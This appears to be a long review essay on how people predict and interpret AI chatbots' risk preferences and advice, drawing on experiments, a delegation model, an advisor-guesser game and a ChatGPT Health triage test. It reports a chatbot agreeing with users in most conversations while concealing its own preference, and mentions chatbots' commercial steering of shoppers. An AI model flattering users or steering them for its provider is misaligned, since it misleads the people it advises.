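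A more serious problem is that participants had to predict the choices of an unnamed chatbot, and chatbots differed widely. The four models' wagers averaged 41 tokens in the 100-token task and 111 in the 200-token task, so participants' predictions of 36 and 97 were reasonable guesses about a chatbot picked at random. The experiment shows that people could not predict GPT-4o's gambles, but it is weaker evidence that they misjudge how chatbots in general handle risk. The evidence that they misjudge chatbots' patience is stronger. People predicted that the chatbot would require 282 tokens in 60 days to give up 150 tokens in 30 days, and none of the four models required more than 224.

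In self-projection, people expect the AI to choose as they would. To measure this, He and colleagues regressed each person's prediction on that person's own choice. The slope was 0.37 in the 100-token task and 0.44 in the 200-token task, so someone who wagered 10 tokens more than another participant predicted, on average, that the chatbot would wager about 4 tokens more. Accuracy cannot explain this pattern, because everyone was predicting the same number.

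These slopes probably understate the effect. Some people choose carelessly, so a wager is a noisy measure of a person's taste for risk, and this noise pulls the slopes towards zero. When He and colleagues corrected for it by using each person's wager in the other gamble, the slopes rose to 0.49 and 0.50. The preregistration, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025), gives the predictions of both kinds of projection and the formula for accuracy, all set before any data came in.

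In September 2025 another 300 people did the same tasks but predicted the choices of other participants. The uncorrected slopes in the two gambles were 0.33 and 0.36, a little lower than for the chatbot, although across all nine problems people projected slightly more onto other humans. Their average predictions in the two gambles were very accurate, at 33 and 84 tokens when the true averages were 31 and 85. People seem to predict a chatbot's choices much as they would a stranger's. This works on average for strangers but fails for a chatbot that does not gamble like the average person. Projecting onto strangers is not clearly irrational, since someone who knows nothing else about a group can treat their own choice as a small piece of evidence about it.

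### Whether participants were only repeating themselves

Someone who had just wagered 40 tokens might predict that the chatbot would also wager 40, out of laziness or because the number was still in their head. To check for such anchoring, He and colleagues asked participants to predict how many of 200 tokens the chatbot would give to a stranger, a tenth problem that participants had not faced themselves. People who had been generous in the other giving problems predicted more generosity here. Participants' choices in each of those problems explained between 11% and 18% of the variation in predictions, while their wagers in the gambles explained less than 4%. This suggests that people project a trait such as generosity, and not just a number they remember.

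The evidence on gambling is less direct because participants had already played both gambles before they predicted the chatbot's wager in either. A person's wager in one gamble explains about 13% of the variation in what they expect the chatbot to wager in the other. Anchoring could also produce this relationship, since people who wager a lot in one gamble tend to wager a lot in the other, and may then give their own wager as their prediction in each. Anchoring is possible even in the giving problem, where someone who remembered giving away a third of their tokens could have answered with a third of 200.

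People who used AI at least two days a week, or paid for a subscription, predicted GPT-4o's choices no better than other participants did, and overall they projected their own choices onto it about as much. Frequent users projected more in the 100-token task (a slope of 0.51, against 0.24 for the others), but with so many comparisons, this difference may be due to chance. Experience may not have helped because people who use a chatbot for tasks like writing emails don't see it gamble, and the experiment gave them no feedback to learn from.

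### How a better-aligned AI can leave users worse off

He and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out how projection would affect people who could delegate decisions to the chatbot, which participants in the experiment could not do. In a simplified version, the best action is ω, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and the user loses the square of any error. The user can act blind by choosing 0, which loses 1 on average. They can investigate, which reveals the best action but takes time and attention equivalent to a loss of c. Or they can delegate to the AI, which takes no effort but produces an action that is off by b, for a loss of b².

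A user prone to anthropomorphic projection foresees only a fraction r of the AI's error b and expects a loss of (r × b)². Suppose r is 0.5 and b is 2.2. The user expects to lose 1.21 by delegating, which is worse than acting blind, and so never delegates. If the developer then improves the AI so that b falls to 1.8, the user expects to lose only 0.81 and delegates whenever investigating would cost more than that. The true loss is 3.24, over three times the loss from acting blind. The AI has become better in every situation, but the user is worse off because the improvement was large enough to make the user delegate and too small to make delegating better than acting blind. A user who knew the true b would not have delegated to either version.

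The harm occurs only in a middle range. When b is below 1, delegating beats acting blind, although this user will still sometimes delegate when investigating would have been worth the effort. The range is wider for people who foresee less. With r at 0.16, as in the 200-token task, a user expects less than 3% of the loss that delegating actually causes.

Self-projection leads to a similar result. If the AI does exactly what is best for the average person, a user whose ideal action differs from that by θ loses θ² by delegating. But a user who projects a share ρ of their own taste onto the AI expects to lose only ((1 − ρ) × θ)². With ρ at 0.5, close to the corrected slopes for the gambles, someone whose θ is 1.8 expects to lose 0.81, delegates, and loses 3.24. Someone whose θ is 2.2 expects to lose 1.21, keeps the decision, and never loses more than 1. The person with the more unusual taste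 does better because they expect a large enough loss to decide against delegating.

The model covers a single decision, and a user who had lost 3.24 a few times would presumably notice. More generally, the participants worked from a description of each task and saw no advice. He and colleagues therefore measured users' starting beliefs, not what users would conclude from a recommendation. Those beliefs still matter, because in the Crawford–Sobel game a user has to know the advisor's bias to interpret its messages. Someone who assumes that a chatbot weighs risks as they do would correct its advice too little. But the experiment cannot show how many recommendations it would take to change that person's mind.

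### Whether there is a stable preference to infer

GPT-4o's two wagers look inconsistent, but a single attitude to risk can explain both. Suppose an agent values x tokens at x to the power of 3/4, a mildly risk-averse curve. Let p be the chance of winning and g the net gain per token wagered, which is 2 in the 100-token task and 1.5 in the 200-token task. The share of tokens f that maximizes the agent's expected utility is

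f = (k − 1) / (k + g), where k = [p × g / (1 − p)]⁴.

This gives wagers of 10 tokens out of 100 and 124 out of 200, very close to GPT-4o's 12 and 123. Two wagers are little evidence for any curve, and no curve of this family fits Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wagered everything on the worse gamble but only 60% on the better one.

Both models are now outdated, but later work has examined the same question in many more. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 models five standard tests of risk-taking, repeating each test 100 times. Some models always wagered everything, while others wagered almost nothing. When the researchers multiplied the stakes by 10 or 100, the bolder models mostly remained bolder than the rest. In a task about dividing money between shares and government bonds, a model's rank at the original stakes explained 95% of the variation in rank at 100 times the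 stakes, but only about half in the two gambling tasks.

Ouyang and colleagues also found a possible source of caution. They trained five models further on a small set of example conversations (178 in the combined version) that favoured harmless, helpful and honest answers. The conversations weren't meant to teach the models about gambling, but a 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8%. Telling the trained models to be bold did not fully undo the change. Caution can therefore be a side effect of training for something else, so a user who wonders whether a chatbot is cautious for their sake or for its maker's may be assuming a motive that doesn't exist.

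Ordinary prompts can still greatly change how much risk a model takes. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small open models a 13-question test of risk tolerance that financial planners use. With a neutral prompt, all six scored in the "average" band. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23 with a neutral prompt, 45 when the prompt encouraged boldness and 16 when it encouraged caution. Companies that build on such a model write prompts their customers never see, so two services running the same model could give very different advice.

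Wang and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices between pairs of gambles followed any standard utility curve. The best curve for one version of Llama predicted 94% of its choices, but the best curve for a small reasoning model predicted 60%, when guessing would get about half right. Calling such a model "risk averse" may not help predict its next choice.

### When choices move and stated beliefs do not

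An irrelevant picture can change how much risk a model takes. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight GPT models choose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. The stock was either good, winning 75% of the time, or bad, winning 25% of the time, and the model had to work out which from the payoffs. Before each choice, the model saw a picture and described what it brought to mind. The instructions said the picture had nothing to do with the investment.

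A good stock earns $5 on average and a bad one loses $5, so a model that cares only about average earnings should choose the stock when the probability that it is good exceeds 80%. The models chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often with cheerful pictures than with gloomy ones, but their stated probabilities hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values. Although only the pictures differed, an observer who assumed that a model acts on its stated probability would have to conclude that its attitude to risk had changed.

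However, when Zheng asked for the probability straight after the picture and before the investment choice, the picture affected both answers. The models' beliefs may therefore have seemed steady partly because of the order of the questions. The picture affected the GPT-5 models less than older ones. Training has similar effects. A version of GPT-4o mini that Zheng trained on favourable restaurant reviews chose the stock 51% of the time, against 42% for a version trained on unfavourable ones.

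This makes it harder to infer a chatbot's risk preference from a few answers. A real conversation contains much irrelevant material, such as a photo or a remark about a bad week, and the user cannot tell how the same model would have answered without it.

### From tests to advice

*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on current models because it compared test results with advice. The study tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and excluded 25 that were not capable or consistent enough for a score to mean much. The remaining 29 answered survey questions about risk, such as how likely they would be to go whitewater rafting, and chose between gambles and sure payments. They also advised people on personal dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training and start a new career. Another AI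 model compared pairs of answers and judged which was riskier.

Models that gave bolder survey answers also gave bolder advice, but their choices between gambles did not predict their advice. Similarly, the survey answers of the 547 human participants predicted how much risk they preferred in advice given to them, while their choices between gambles did not. When people wrote advice for others, neither their survey answers nor their gambles predicted how risky that advice was.

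The tasks in He and colleagues' study closely resemble these gambles, so even a participant who predicted GPT-4o's wagers perfectly would probably have learned little about how bold its advice is. The tasks are also less useful for studying current models. Fish and colleagues found that models often treat small gambles as arithmetic problems and pick the option with the higher average payoff. A current model might well wager everything in both tasks and still give cautious advice, such as telling a user to keep their job.

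Claude Opus 5 shows that a risk preference can depend on the kind of question. On a scale of 1 to 7, it rated its likelihood of going rafting at high water a 5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 1 and xAI's Grok 4.20 chose 6. Claude and Gemini both chose a certain $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million, although the gamble is worth $100,000 on average. Grok took the gamble. Someone who had seen only one of Claude's answers would have grouped it with Grok based on the rafting or with Gemini based on the money.

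The more capable models, which also answered more consistently, do seem to have a stable risk preference that users could infer, at least within one kind of question. When Fish and colleagues tested newer models, the five that passed the consistency check roughly followed the same relationship between survey answers and advice. But the effect is modest. A model that scores one point higher on the seven-point survey is about 5 percentage points more likely to recommend the riskier option. On average, the models were slightly more cautious than people and differed less from one another than people do.

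Fish and colleagues also checked whether the models were adapting to the user's risk tolerance, and reported no detectable effect. The estimate was 3 percentage points per survey point, with a standard error of 2.4, so an effect as large as that of the model's own score remains possible. The users had not stated their risk tolerance, so the models could only have guessed it from how the users described their dilemmas.

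### Chatbots and professional financial advisors

Whether a chatbot seems cautious also depends on what it is compared with. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared GPT-4o and a small Gemini model with the professionals they might replace, 190 private-banking advisors in Western Europe. Each advisor and model chose one of seven portfolios, from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest), for each of the same ten fictional clients. The professionals averaged 3.68. With only the client's details in the prompt, GPT-4o averaged 0.19 steps lower and Gemini 1.15 steps lower. Under the paper's assumptions, each step towards safety lowers expected return by about one percentage point a year.

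The comparison does not show which advice was better for the clients. The professionals answered in late 2019 and early 2020, and both AI models have since been superseded. The professionals' advice also reflected their own tastes, as those with riskier portfolios were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients. When Baeckström and Matkovskyy put an advisor's personal details, including the advisor's portfolio, into the prompt, GPT-4o showed no such tendency. Gemini did, even though they had instructed it to disregard those details.

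Human advisors thus project themselves onto clients, much as He and colleagues' participants projected themselves onto a chatbot. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) found the same habit in a 2015 German survey, among both the 424 professionals and the 450 members of the public with basic financial knowledge. The professionals recommended putting about 4.5 percentage points less into risky assets than the lay advisors did. A chatbot whose advice seems cautious compared with a friend's may therefore be closer to what a professional would recommend.

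In financial advice, a model's own tendency may also matter less than what the client tells it. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on 800 real household profiles, changing only the client's answer to a question about risk tolerance. This moved the recommended share of stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points, compared with only 0.6 to 4.2 points when an identical prompt was repeated. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) cites another comparison, in which models responded far more strongly to clients' risk preferences than human advisors did, though the models' recommendations also had a substantial random element.

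If a chatbot follows the client's stated tolerance this closely, clients who expect it to share their attitude to risk are partly right. The model by He and colleagues allows for this by letting θ stand for whatever the AI does not know about the user. But a client's answer to one question is an unreliable measure of their tolerance. According to *Same Person, Different Advice*, 41% of households in a national US panel gave a different answer two years later. Warning the models about this made some of them steadier, but it also moved their recommendations for cautious clients towards a generic middle allocation. Clients who had said they were unwilling to take any risk then got a recommendation of 22% in stocks, instead of 4%.

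## Inferring bias from a run of advice: the advisor–guesser experiment

A user may start out assuming that a chatbot weighs risks as they do, but can revise that view as its advice accumulates. An advisor that expects more questions then has a reason to consider how each answer affects its reputation. Economists call this reputational cheap talk, because each message changes how much the user will trust the next.

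In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) showed that an advisor with uncertain motives can become credible by being consistently accurate, and described when the advisor benefits from exploiting that credibility. In Sobel's model, an honest advisor always tells the truth. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) let the honest advisor plan ahead too, and found that it may then have a reason to lie.

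In one of Morris's examples, a risk-averse investor asks an advisor about a risky asset. The advisor may share the investor's interests, or may want to get rid of surplus stock and so always say "buy". Suppose the investor thinks there is an 80% chance that the advisor is honest, and an honest advisor's information is right 80% of the time. If honest advisors report what they know, "buy" damages the advisor's reputation even when the asset does well. The chance that the advisor is honest falls from 80% to 76%, because a dishonest advisor was certain to say "buy" and an honest one was not. If the asset does badly, the chance falls to 44%. "Don't buy" raises it to 100%, whether or not the advice turns out to be right.

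Reputation matters for the next asset. In Morris's model the investor chooses a level of investment equal to the probability that the asset will do well. After a "buy" from an advisor with reputation λ and accuracy γ, that is

(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ).

With γ at 80%, the investor responds to the next "buy" by investing 80% if the advisor's reputation is perfect, 68% if it is 76%, and 59% if it is 44%. An honest advisor who cares more about the next decision than this one may therefore say "don't buy" about an asset it believes in. Investors who understand this learn less from "don't buy", and Morris proves that they learn nothing from an honest advisor's advice if the future matters enough to it. An advisor that says "don't buy" to protect its reputation looks cautious to the investor, but its advice doesn't depend on how it weighs losses against gains. Chung and Harbaugh's unbiased consultants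 did much the same in a single encounter when they pushed the low-commission project.

Advisors may also want to look competent, a motive that Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002) studied in *Professional Advice*. The two aims conflict when an advisor keeps answering the same question while evidence comes in. Users may suspect an agenda if the answer never changes, or doubt that the advisor knows much if it does. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) ran an experiment on this dilemma in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*.

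### The hidden pot

At the start of the game a computer picks a blue or a red pot with equal probability and keeps it throughout. The blue pot holds three blue balls and two red ones, and the red pot the reverse. In each period the advisor draws three balls, putting each one back, and sends the guesser a hint, "blue" or "red". The guesser sees the hint but not the balls, and guesses the colour of the pot. Nobody learns the true colour until the game ends, after 10 or 20 periods.

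An unbiased advisor earns points whenever the guesser is right. A blue-biased or red-biased advisor earns them whenever the guesser names that colour. Guessers know the chance that their advisor is unbiased (50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the condition) and that the two biases are equally likely. In two conditions guessers also draw one ball themselves each period, and in three conditions a computer plays the advisor. Points raise the chance of winning 500 yen in a lottery instead of converting directly into money, so a guesser should name the more likely colour regardless of their attitude to risk.

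Kamijo and colleagues ran the game online with 262 participants from a pool at Waseda University in Japan, in sessions between January 2022 and November 2025. They did not preregister the experiment, and each of the eight conditions had only about 20 guessers.

### What five identical hints imply

Suppose the chance that the advisor is unbiased starts at 80%, and the guesser hears "red" five times in a row. Unbiased human advisors mostly reported whichever colour came up more often in that period's three draws, a rule that fits 89.5% of their hints. Such a hint matches the pot with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. The probability of five identical hints, all right or all wrong, is therefore

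0.648⁵ + 0.352⁵ ≈ 0.12.

A biased advisor who always names the same colour gives five identical hints with probability 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the advisor is unbiased falls to

(0.8 × 0.12) / (0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.32.

The advisor is now about twice as likely to be biased as unbiased, but a guesser with no other information should still say "red". If the advisor is biased, the hints carry no information about the pot, so red and blue remain equally likely. If the advisor is unbiased, five "red" hints make a red pot about 95% likely. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives a 65% chance of red. The table extends the calculation to other runs.

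| Identical hints in a row | Chance the advisor is unbiased | Chance the hint is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 62% |
| 2 | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 56% | 70% |
| 5 | 32% | 65% |
| 10 | 5% | 52% |

After ten identical hints, the guesser can be almost certain that the advisor is biased and still have no better option than to follow the hint. In the cough example, by contrast, the user should stop following "go" after the third time. The illness was uncommon and a visit was worthwhile only if the risk was above 30%, so weak evidence was not enough. In the pot game, both colours start at 50% and both errors are equally bad, so any evidence is enough to decide the guess.

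This changes when guessers have their own information. Each ball a guesser draws shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5. Five "red" hints put the odds on a red pot at about 1.8 to 1, so a guesser who has drawn two more blue balls than red should say "blue", because the odds fall to 1.8/1.5², or about 0.8 to 1. Kamijo and colleagues prove that in this case, honest reporting and full obedience cannot be an equilibrium if bias is likely enough, or if guessers see enough balls over a long enough game.

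The strength of the inference also depends on how the advisor uses evidence. The theory assumes an unbiased advisor who counts every ball drawn so far, as the computers did. Such an advisor changes its hint less often as more balls are drawn, and gives five identical hints with a probability of about 0.63, ignoring the occasional errors programmed into the computers. Five identical hints therefore lower the chance that it is unbiased only from 80% to 72%. Users can't judge how suspicious a run of identical advice is unless they know whether the advisor weighs all the evidence or reacts to the latest.

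### What guessers did

Under the theory, guessers without balls of their own should follow every hint. When the advisor was a human who might be biased, they followed about 75% of the hints. The hints in these conditions were right about 60% of the time and the guesses about 53%, so guessers would have scored more points by following every hint.

Kamijo and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how compliance depends on the pattern of hints. The table applies their estimates to a typical guesser in the fifth period who has seen no balls.

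| Advisor | Second identical hint | Reversal | Fifth identical hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, possibly biased | 86% | 78% | 75% |
| Human, known to be unbiased | 95% | 87% | 97% |
| Computer, possibly biased | 94% | 89% | 93% |
| Computer, known to be unbiased | 97% | 93% | 99% |

With a possibly biased human advisor, both repetition and reversal reduced compliance. Repetition no longer reduced compliance when guessers knew that the advisor was unbiased, which is good evidence that the effect came from suspicion of the advisor's motives. Guessers were right to grow suspicious, but they should not have rejected the hint, because it was still the only information they had, even if the advisor was probably biased. Rejecting it greatly lowers their chance of being right after five identical hints, when the hint is right 65% of the time, but makes almost no difference after ten.

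Guessers still distrusted reversals when they knew that the advisor was unbiased. Kamijo and colleagues interpret this as doubt about the advisor's knowledge. The distrust may also have been sensible, given how the human advisors behaved. If an unbiased advisor reports only the latest three balls, then after "red, red, red, blue" there are two more hints for red than for blue, and the pot is red with a probability of 77%, so a guesser is right to ignore the reversal and stick with red. The computer advisors counted all the balls but sent the wrong hint 10% of the time, so a lone reversal after a long run was probably an error. Distrusting repeated hints is therefore more clearly poor reasoning than distrusting reversals.

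After the game, guessers chose between a series of bets that revealed how likely they thought it was that their advisor was unbiased. Each reversal raised this estimate by about 1.5 percentage points. A reversal therefore made guessers think better of the advisor's motives but less inclined to follow its hint. They were right to raise their estimate, since in the theory a biased advisor never reverses and a single reversal proves that the advisor is unbiased. Reversals were much weaker evidence among real people, because biased advisors reversed 2.9 times in ten periods on average and unbiased ones 3.7 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Some biased advisors may have been protecting their reputations, as Sobel's theory suggests, while others may have played carelessly.

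These estimates cannot show whether guessers became as suspicious as they should have, because the bets could record a change of at most 20 percentage points in either direction. A guesser whose estimate fell from 80% to 32% would have appeared in the data at about 60%.

Guessers who drew their own balls relied mainly on their running tally. They were far more likely to follow a hint that matched the tally, while a match with the latest ball alone made no difference. They were still less likely to follow repeated hints, but overall they followed hints about as often as guessers without balls. They also rejected more of the wrong hints, and their guesses were right about 63% of the time, compared with 53% for guessers without balls. That gain is uncertain because there were so few guessers, but it doesn't support the worry that a little independent knowledge makes people worse at using advice.

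### When the advisor is a computer

Guessers followed computer advisors more often than human advisors, by about 6 percentage points overall. The difference was larger when the advisor was biased, though only 44 guessers in the experiment had a biased advisor. They followed about 67% of a biased human's hints and 82% of a biased computer's, a gap of 15.2 percentage points with a standard error of 6.7. For unbiased advisors, the gap was 3 percentage points, well within the range expected by chance.

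The extra compliance with biased computers did no harm in this game, because a hint given regardless of the balls is right half the time, and so is a guess made regardless of the hint. It would do harm where biased advice leads people towards something costly, such as an unnecessary purchase.

Kamijo and colleagues suggest that people trust computers because they see no hidden agenda in them, and they propose algorithmic advice as a way to restore trust in controversial areas of policy. Their experiment can't support this explanation, because they described the computer's rules to the guessers in full. Guessers knew that a biased computer nearly always names its own colour, that an unbiased one counts all the balls so far, and that each sends the wrong hint 10% of the time. Guessers with a human advisor knew what the advisor would earn, but had to work out how the advisor would behave. Guessers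 may therefore have followed the computer's advice more often because they knew its rule, not because it was a machine. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed human advisors bound by the same disclosed rule, or computers whose rule they kept secret.

Guessers' beliefs also fit poorly with the suggestion that people followed computers because they thought them impartial. For a given number of reversals, guessers rated computers 5.6 percentage points *less* likely than humans to be unbiased. Part of that gap may come from the length of the games. Human advisors who might be biased played for 10 periods and computers for 20, so the same number of reversals meant a steadier, more suspicious record. Even so, the answers don't support the suggestion. Another possible reason for following computers is that a biased human earned points from each success, so ignoring the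 hint denied that person a reward, while ignoring a computer's hint denied no one anything.

The claim that the dilemma disappears with computers also holds only for computers that guessers knew to be unbiased. In the statistical model, the penalty for reversals was nearly as large with possibly biased computers as with humans (a coefficient of −0.75, against −0.85). The penalty for repetition was about a quarter as large as with humans (−0.07, against −0.25), but even this difference could be due to chance. The paper's separate estimates for computers with a 50% and an 80% chance of being unbiased are identical to the last digit, which must be a copying error, so readers cannot check whether the level of suspicion mattered.

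### Whether people think machines have no agenda

Experiments that keep a message the same and change its supposed source provide direct evidence that people think AI has less of an agenda than a human. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) gave 2,116 people messages that argued against their own views on subjects such as universal healthcare and vaccination. Participants who thought ChatGPT had written the healthcare message rated its source as less biased than those who thought an expert had (4.21 against 5.06), and as less intent on persuading them (5.26 against 6.54), though they still saw considerable intent to persuade. ChatGPT also had a smaller advantage over an ordinary study participant.

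Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected the same pattern but found the opposite. Participants debated a Covid-19 conspiracy theory they believed in with a chatbot. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought it was a person, such as a journalist or a social worker in training. The chatbot had the same instructions in both cases. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 percentage points in the first group and 13 in the second, and the first group rated the chatbot as clearly less neutral.

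Two features of the study weaken that result. Participants rated neutrality after the debate, so those who had not changed their minds may have blamed the chatbot for failing to persuade them. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which removed sceptics from only one group. Even so, the study counts against the idea that people generally see machines as impartial. Ballot and colleagues suggest that disappointing experiences with chatbots and negative news coverage may have changed how people see them, and that people examine the source more closely when their own health is involved. Lu and colleagues' participants, by contrast, read a single message and did not argue with anyone.

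For many people, this belief may reflect the lack of an opinion more than a conviction. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss one of their economic misconceptions with GPT-4.1, which tried to correct it. Most participants who received no warning about bias had no strong view of ChatGPT's political leanings. A short message beforehand saying that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party reduced the conversation's persuasive effect by 28%, and this reduction did not differ reliably between Democrats and Republicans. Participants therefore became suspicious because of what they were told about the advisor, before they had seen any of its arguments.

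A record of past advice may matter less than such a warning. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, had participants discuss everyday moral dilemmas with a real language model. Neither the model's past performance nor its perceived trustworthiness affected how persuasive it was. People seemed to judge each answer by itself, although absurd reasons could put them off. If users treat advice about money or health in the same way, they could miss a chatbot's consistent bias for a long time. The guessers did combine hints across rounds, but they were answering the same question repeatedly and each hint was a single word. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong? (2026)* points out that earlier experiments on repeated advice used only such fixed formats. A natural conversation gives users more evidence of an advisor's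 competence, but it also gives the advisor more ways to persuade them.

One of those ways is agreeing with the user. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the split in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. On seven-point scales, participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human advisors (5.64 against 4.35) and also as more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with and reassure them (5.68 against 4.81). The transcripts are consistent with the sycophancy ratings, since the chatbot endorsed the user's plans in 87% of conversations and human advisors did so in 47%.

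The trust ratings included a question about whether the advisor was loyal and meant to serve the participant's best interest. But they also covered competence and effort, and the chatbot wrote about eight times as many words as the humans. Ratings of whether the advisor had tried to manipulate the participant were very low and did not clearly differ between the chatbot (1.41) and humans (1.58). This gives little support to the idea that people think chatbots have purer motives than humans do.

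With both kinds of advisor, participants who perceived more sycophancy perceived less manipulation. An advisor that kept recommending the same colour aroused suspicion in the pot game, but one that keeps agreeing with the user in conversation seems to reduce it, even though the user learns very little from a "yes" that the advisor would have given to almost any plan. People who look for a hidden agenda only in advice they dislike would miss an advisor that pleases them to serve its provider, which may be one reason shoppers often fail to notice a chatbot's commercial steering. In this study, neither the trust nor the agreement had a detectable effect on behaviour. Average donations were £26 after talking to the chatbot, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice.

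The chatbot's agreeableness also hid what it would have chosen by itself. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount to users, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. A user who inferred the model's own generosity from its advice would have been wrong by about £60. More conversations of this kind would not correct the error, because the advice followed the user's own plans.

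## Is a medical chatbot cautious? The ChatGPT Health triage test

There is no correct amount to give to charity, so Maier and colleagues could compare the chatbot's suggestions only with its own choice and with human advice. In medicine, physicians can judge how urgently someone needs care, which gives researchers a standard for deciding whether a chatbot errs on the side of caution. Many people use chatbots to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 survey by the health research organization KFF in which 41% of people who get health information from AI said this was a major reason.

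OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its triage, meaning its judgment of how soon a patient needs care, for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They put each of the 60 cases to the chatbot in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, added an obstacle such as poor insurance, or added a remark such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious. In each of its 960 answers, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency room now.

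Three physicians set the correct level from clinical guidelines and agreed closely. They accepted only one level in half of the cases and either of two neighbouring levels in the rest. The table gives the results for the cases with one correct level.

| Physicians' level | Cases | Answers | Too low | Correct | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | – | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 6.2% | 93.0% | 0.8% |
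| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 1.2% | 76.9% | 21.9% |
| Emergency room | 4 | 64 | 51.6% | 48.4% | – |

ChatGPT Health therefore sent people to a doctor in 83 of the 128 answers where staying at home was correct, and rated emergencies as less urgent than they were in 33 of 64. Some reports get these figures wrong. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives 35% and 48% as the error rates for stay-at-home cases and emergencies, but those are the shares of correct answers. The mistake is easy to make because the original study's abstract prints both numbers straight after the word "failures".

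The figure for emergencies is based on just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), which is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone short of insulin. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot gave the right answer all 128 times. A journal reviewer also objected, in the peer review file published with the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, that 960 answers are not 960 separate tests, because most of the variations hardly changed the advice.

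### Cautious about appointments, bold about emergencies

A triage system with these options needs more than one threshold. When the choice is between staying home and seeing a doctor, a false alarm leads to a needless appointment and a miss leaves an illness untreated. When the choice is between a doctor and the emergency room, a false alarm leads to a needless hospital trip and a miss delays emergency care. These errors differ in seriousness, so the thresholds can differ too. An advisor that recommends a doctor at a 5% risk, but the emergency room only above 50%, would seem too cautious to someone with a cold and reckless to someone with chest pain.

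ChatGPT Health's errors roughly fit this pattern. At the lower boundary, it sent 65% of the home cases to a doctor, but told people to stay at home in only 8 of the 128 answers where they should have seen a doctor within weeks. At the upper boundary, it rated 52% of the emergencies too low and sent 22% of the less urgent cases to the emergency room. When the physicians would have accepted either a doctor within 48 hours or the emergency room, it chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. Those answers cover 12 scenarios, so they are better evidence of a lean toward less urgent care than the 52% figure, which comes from two scenarios.

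Most people at home can describe their symptoms but have no laboratory results. Supplementary tables by Ramaswamy and colleagues show that in such cases, when the patient could have stayed at home, the chatbot's advice was too cautious in 61 of 64 answers. For someone who has used the system only for minor complaints, such as a sore throat and a few skipped heartbeats, "it always exaggerates" is an accurate summary of their experience, and treating every answer as one level less urgent is a sensible correction.

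Then the user has an asthma attack that the inhaler does not stop. The chatbot says to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, as it did in 28 of 32 answers about asthma. The user lowers the urgency by one level and decides to make an appointment in the next few weeks. The chatbot's advice was already one level too low by the physicians' standard, so the user's decision is two levels too low. The user reasoned well from the chatbot's earlier advice, but that advice contained no information about emergencies. Laidlaw and Russell's theorem explains why: an observer learns about a threshold only from cases near it, and a sore throat is far from the threshold for emergency care.

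Someone who has read that the chatbot misses half of all emergencies could make the opposite mistake and treat every answer as one level more urgent than stated. In the cases with one correct level, roughly four in five of the "24 to 48 hours" answers were not about emergencies. Emergencies are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in this test, so most of the extra hospital trips would be needless. The chatbot's own "go to the emergency room" answers were correct less than half the time.

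### Why this may not be a risk preference at all

A high threshold alone cannot explain the missed emergencies. The physicians were certain these cases were emergencies, and an equally certain advisor would recommend the emergency room at any threshold below 100%. The system must have rated the danger lower than the physicians did, or defined an emergency differently. Similarly, an advisor that was certain a patient could stay at home would recommend it however cautious it was.

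Weak evidence combined with ordinary good sense can produce the whole pattern. Number the levels from 1 (home) to 4 (emergency room) and suppose that all four are equally common, so that the average is 2.5. An advisor with imprecise evidence about a case keeps its squared errors smallest by moving its estimate part of the way towards the average. If u is the true level, and r is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the evidence is, the advisor's estimate will on average be

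2.5 + r × (u − 2.5).

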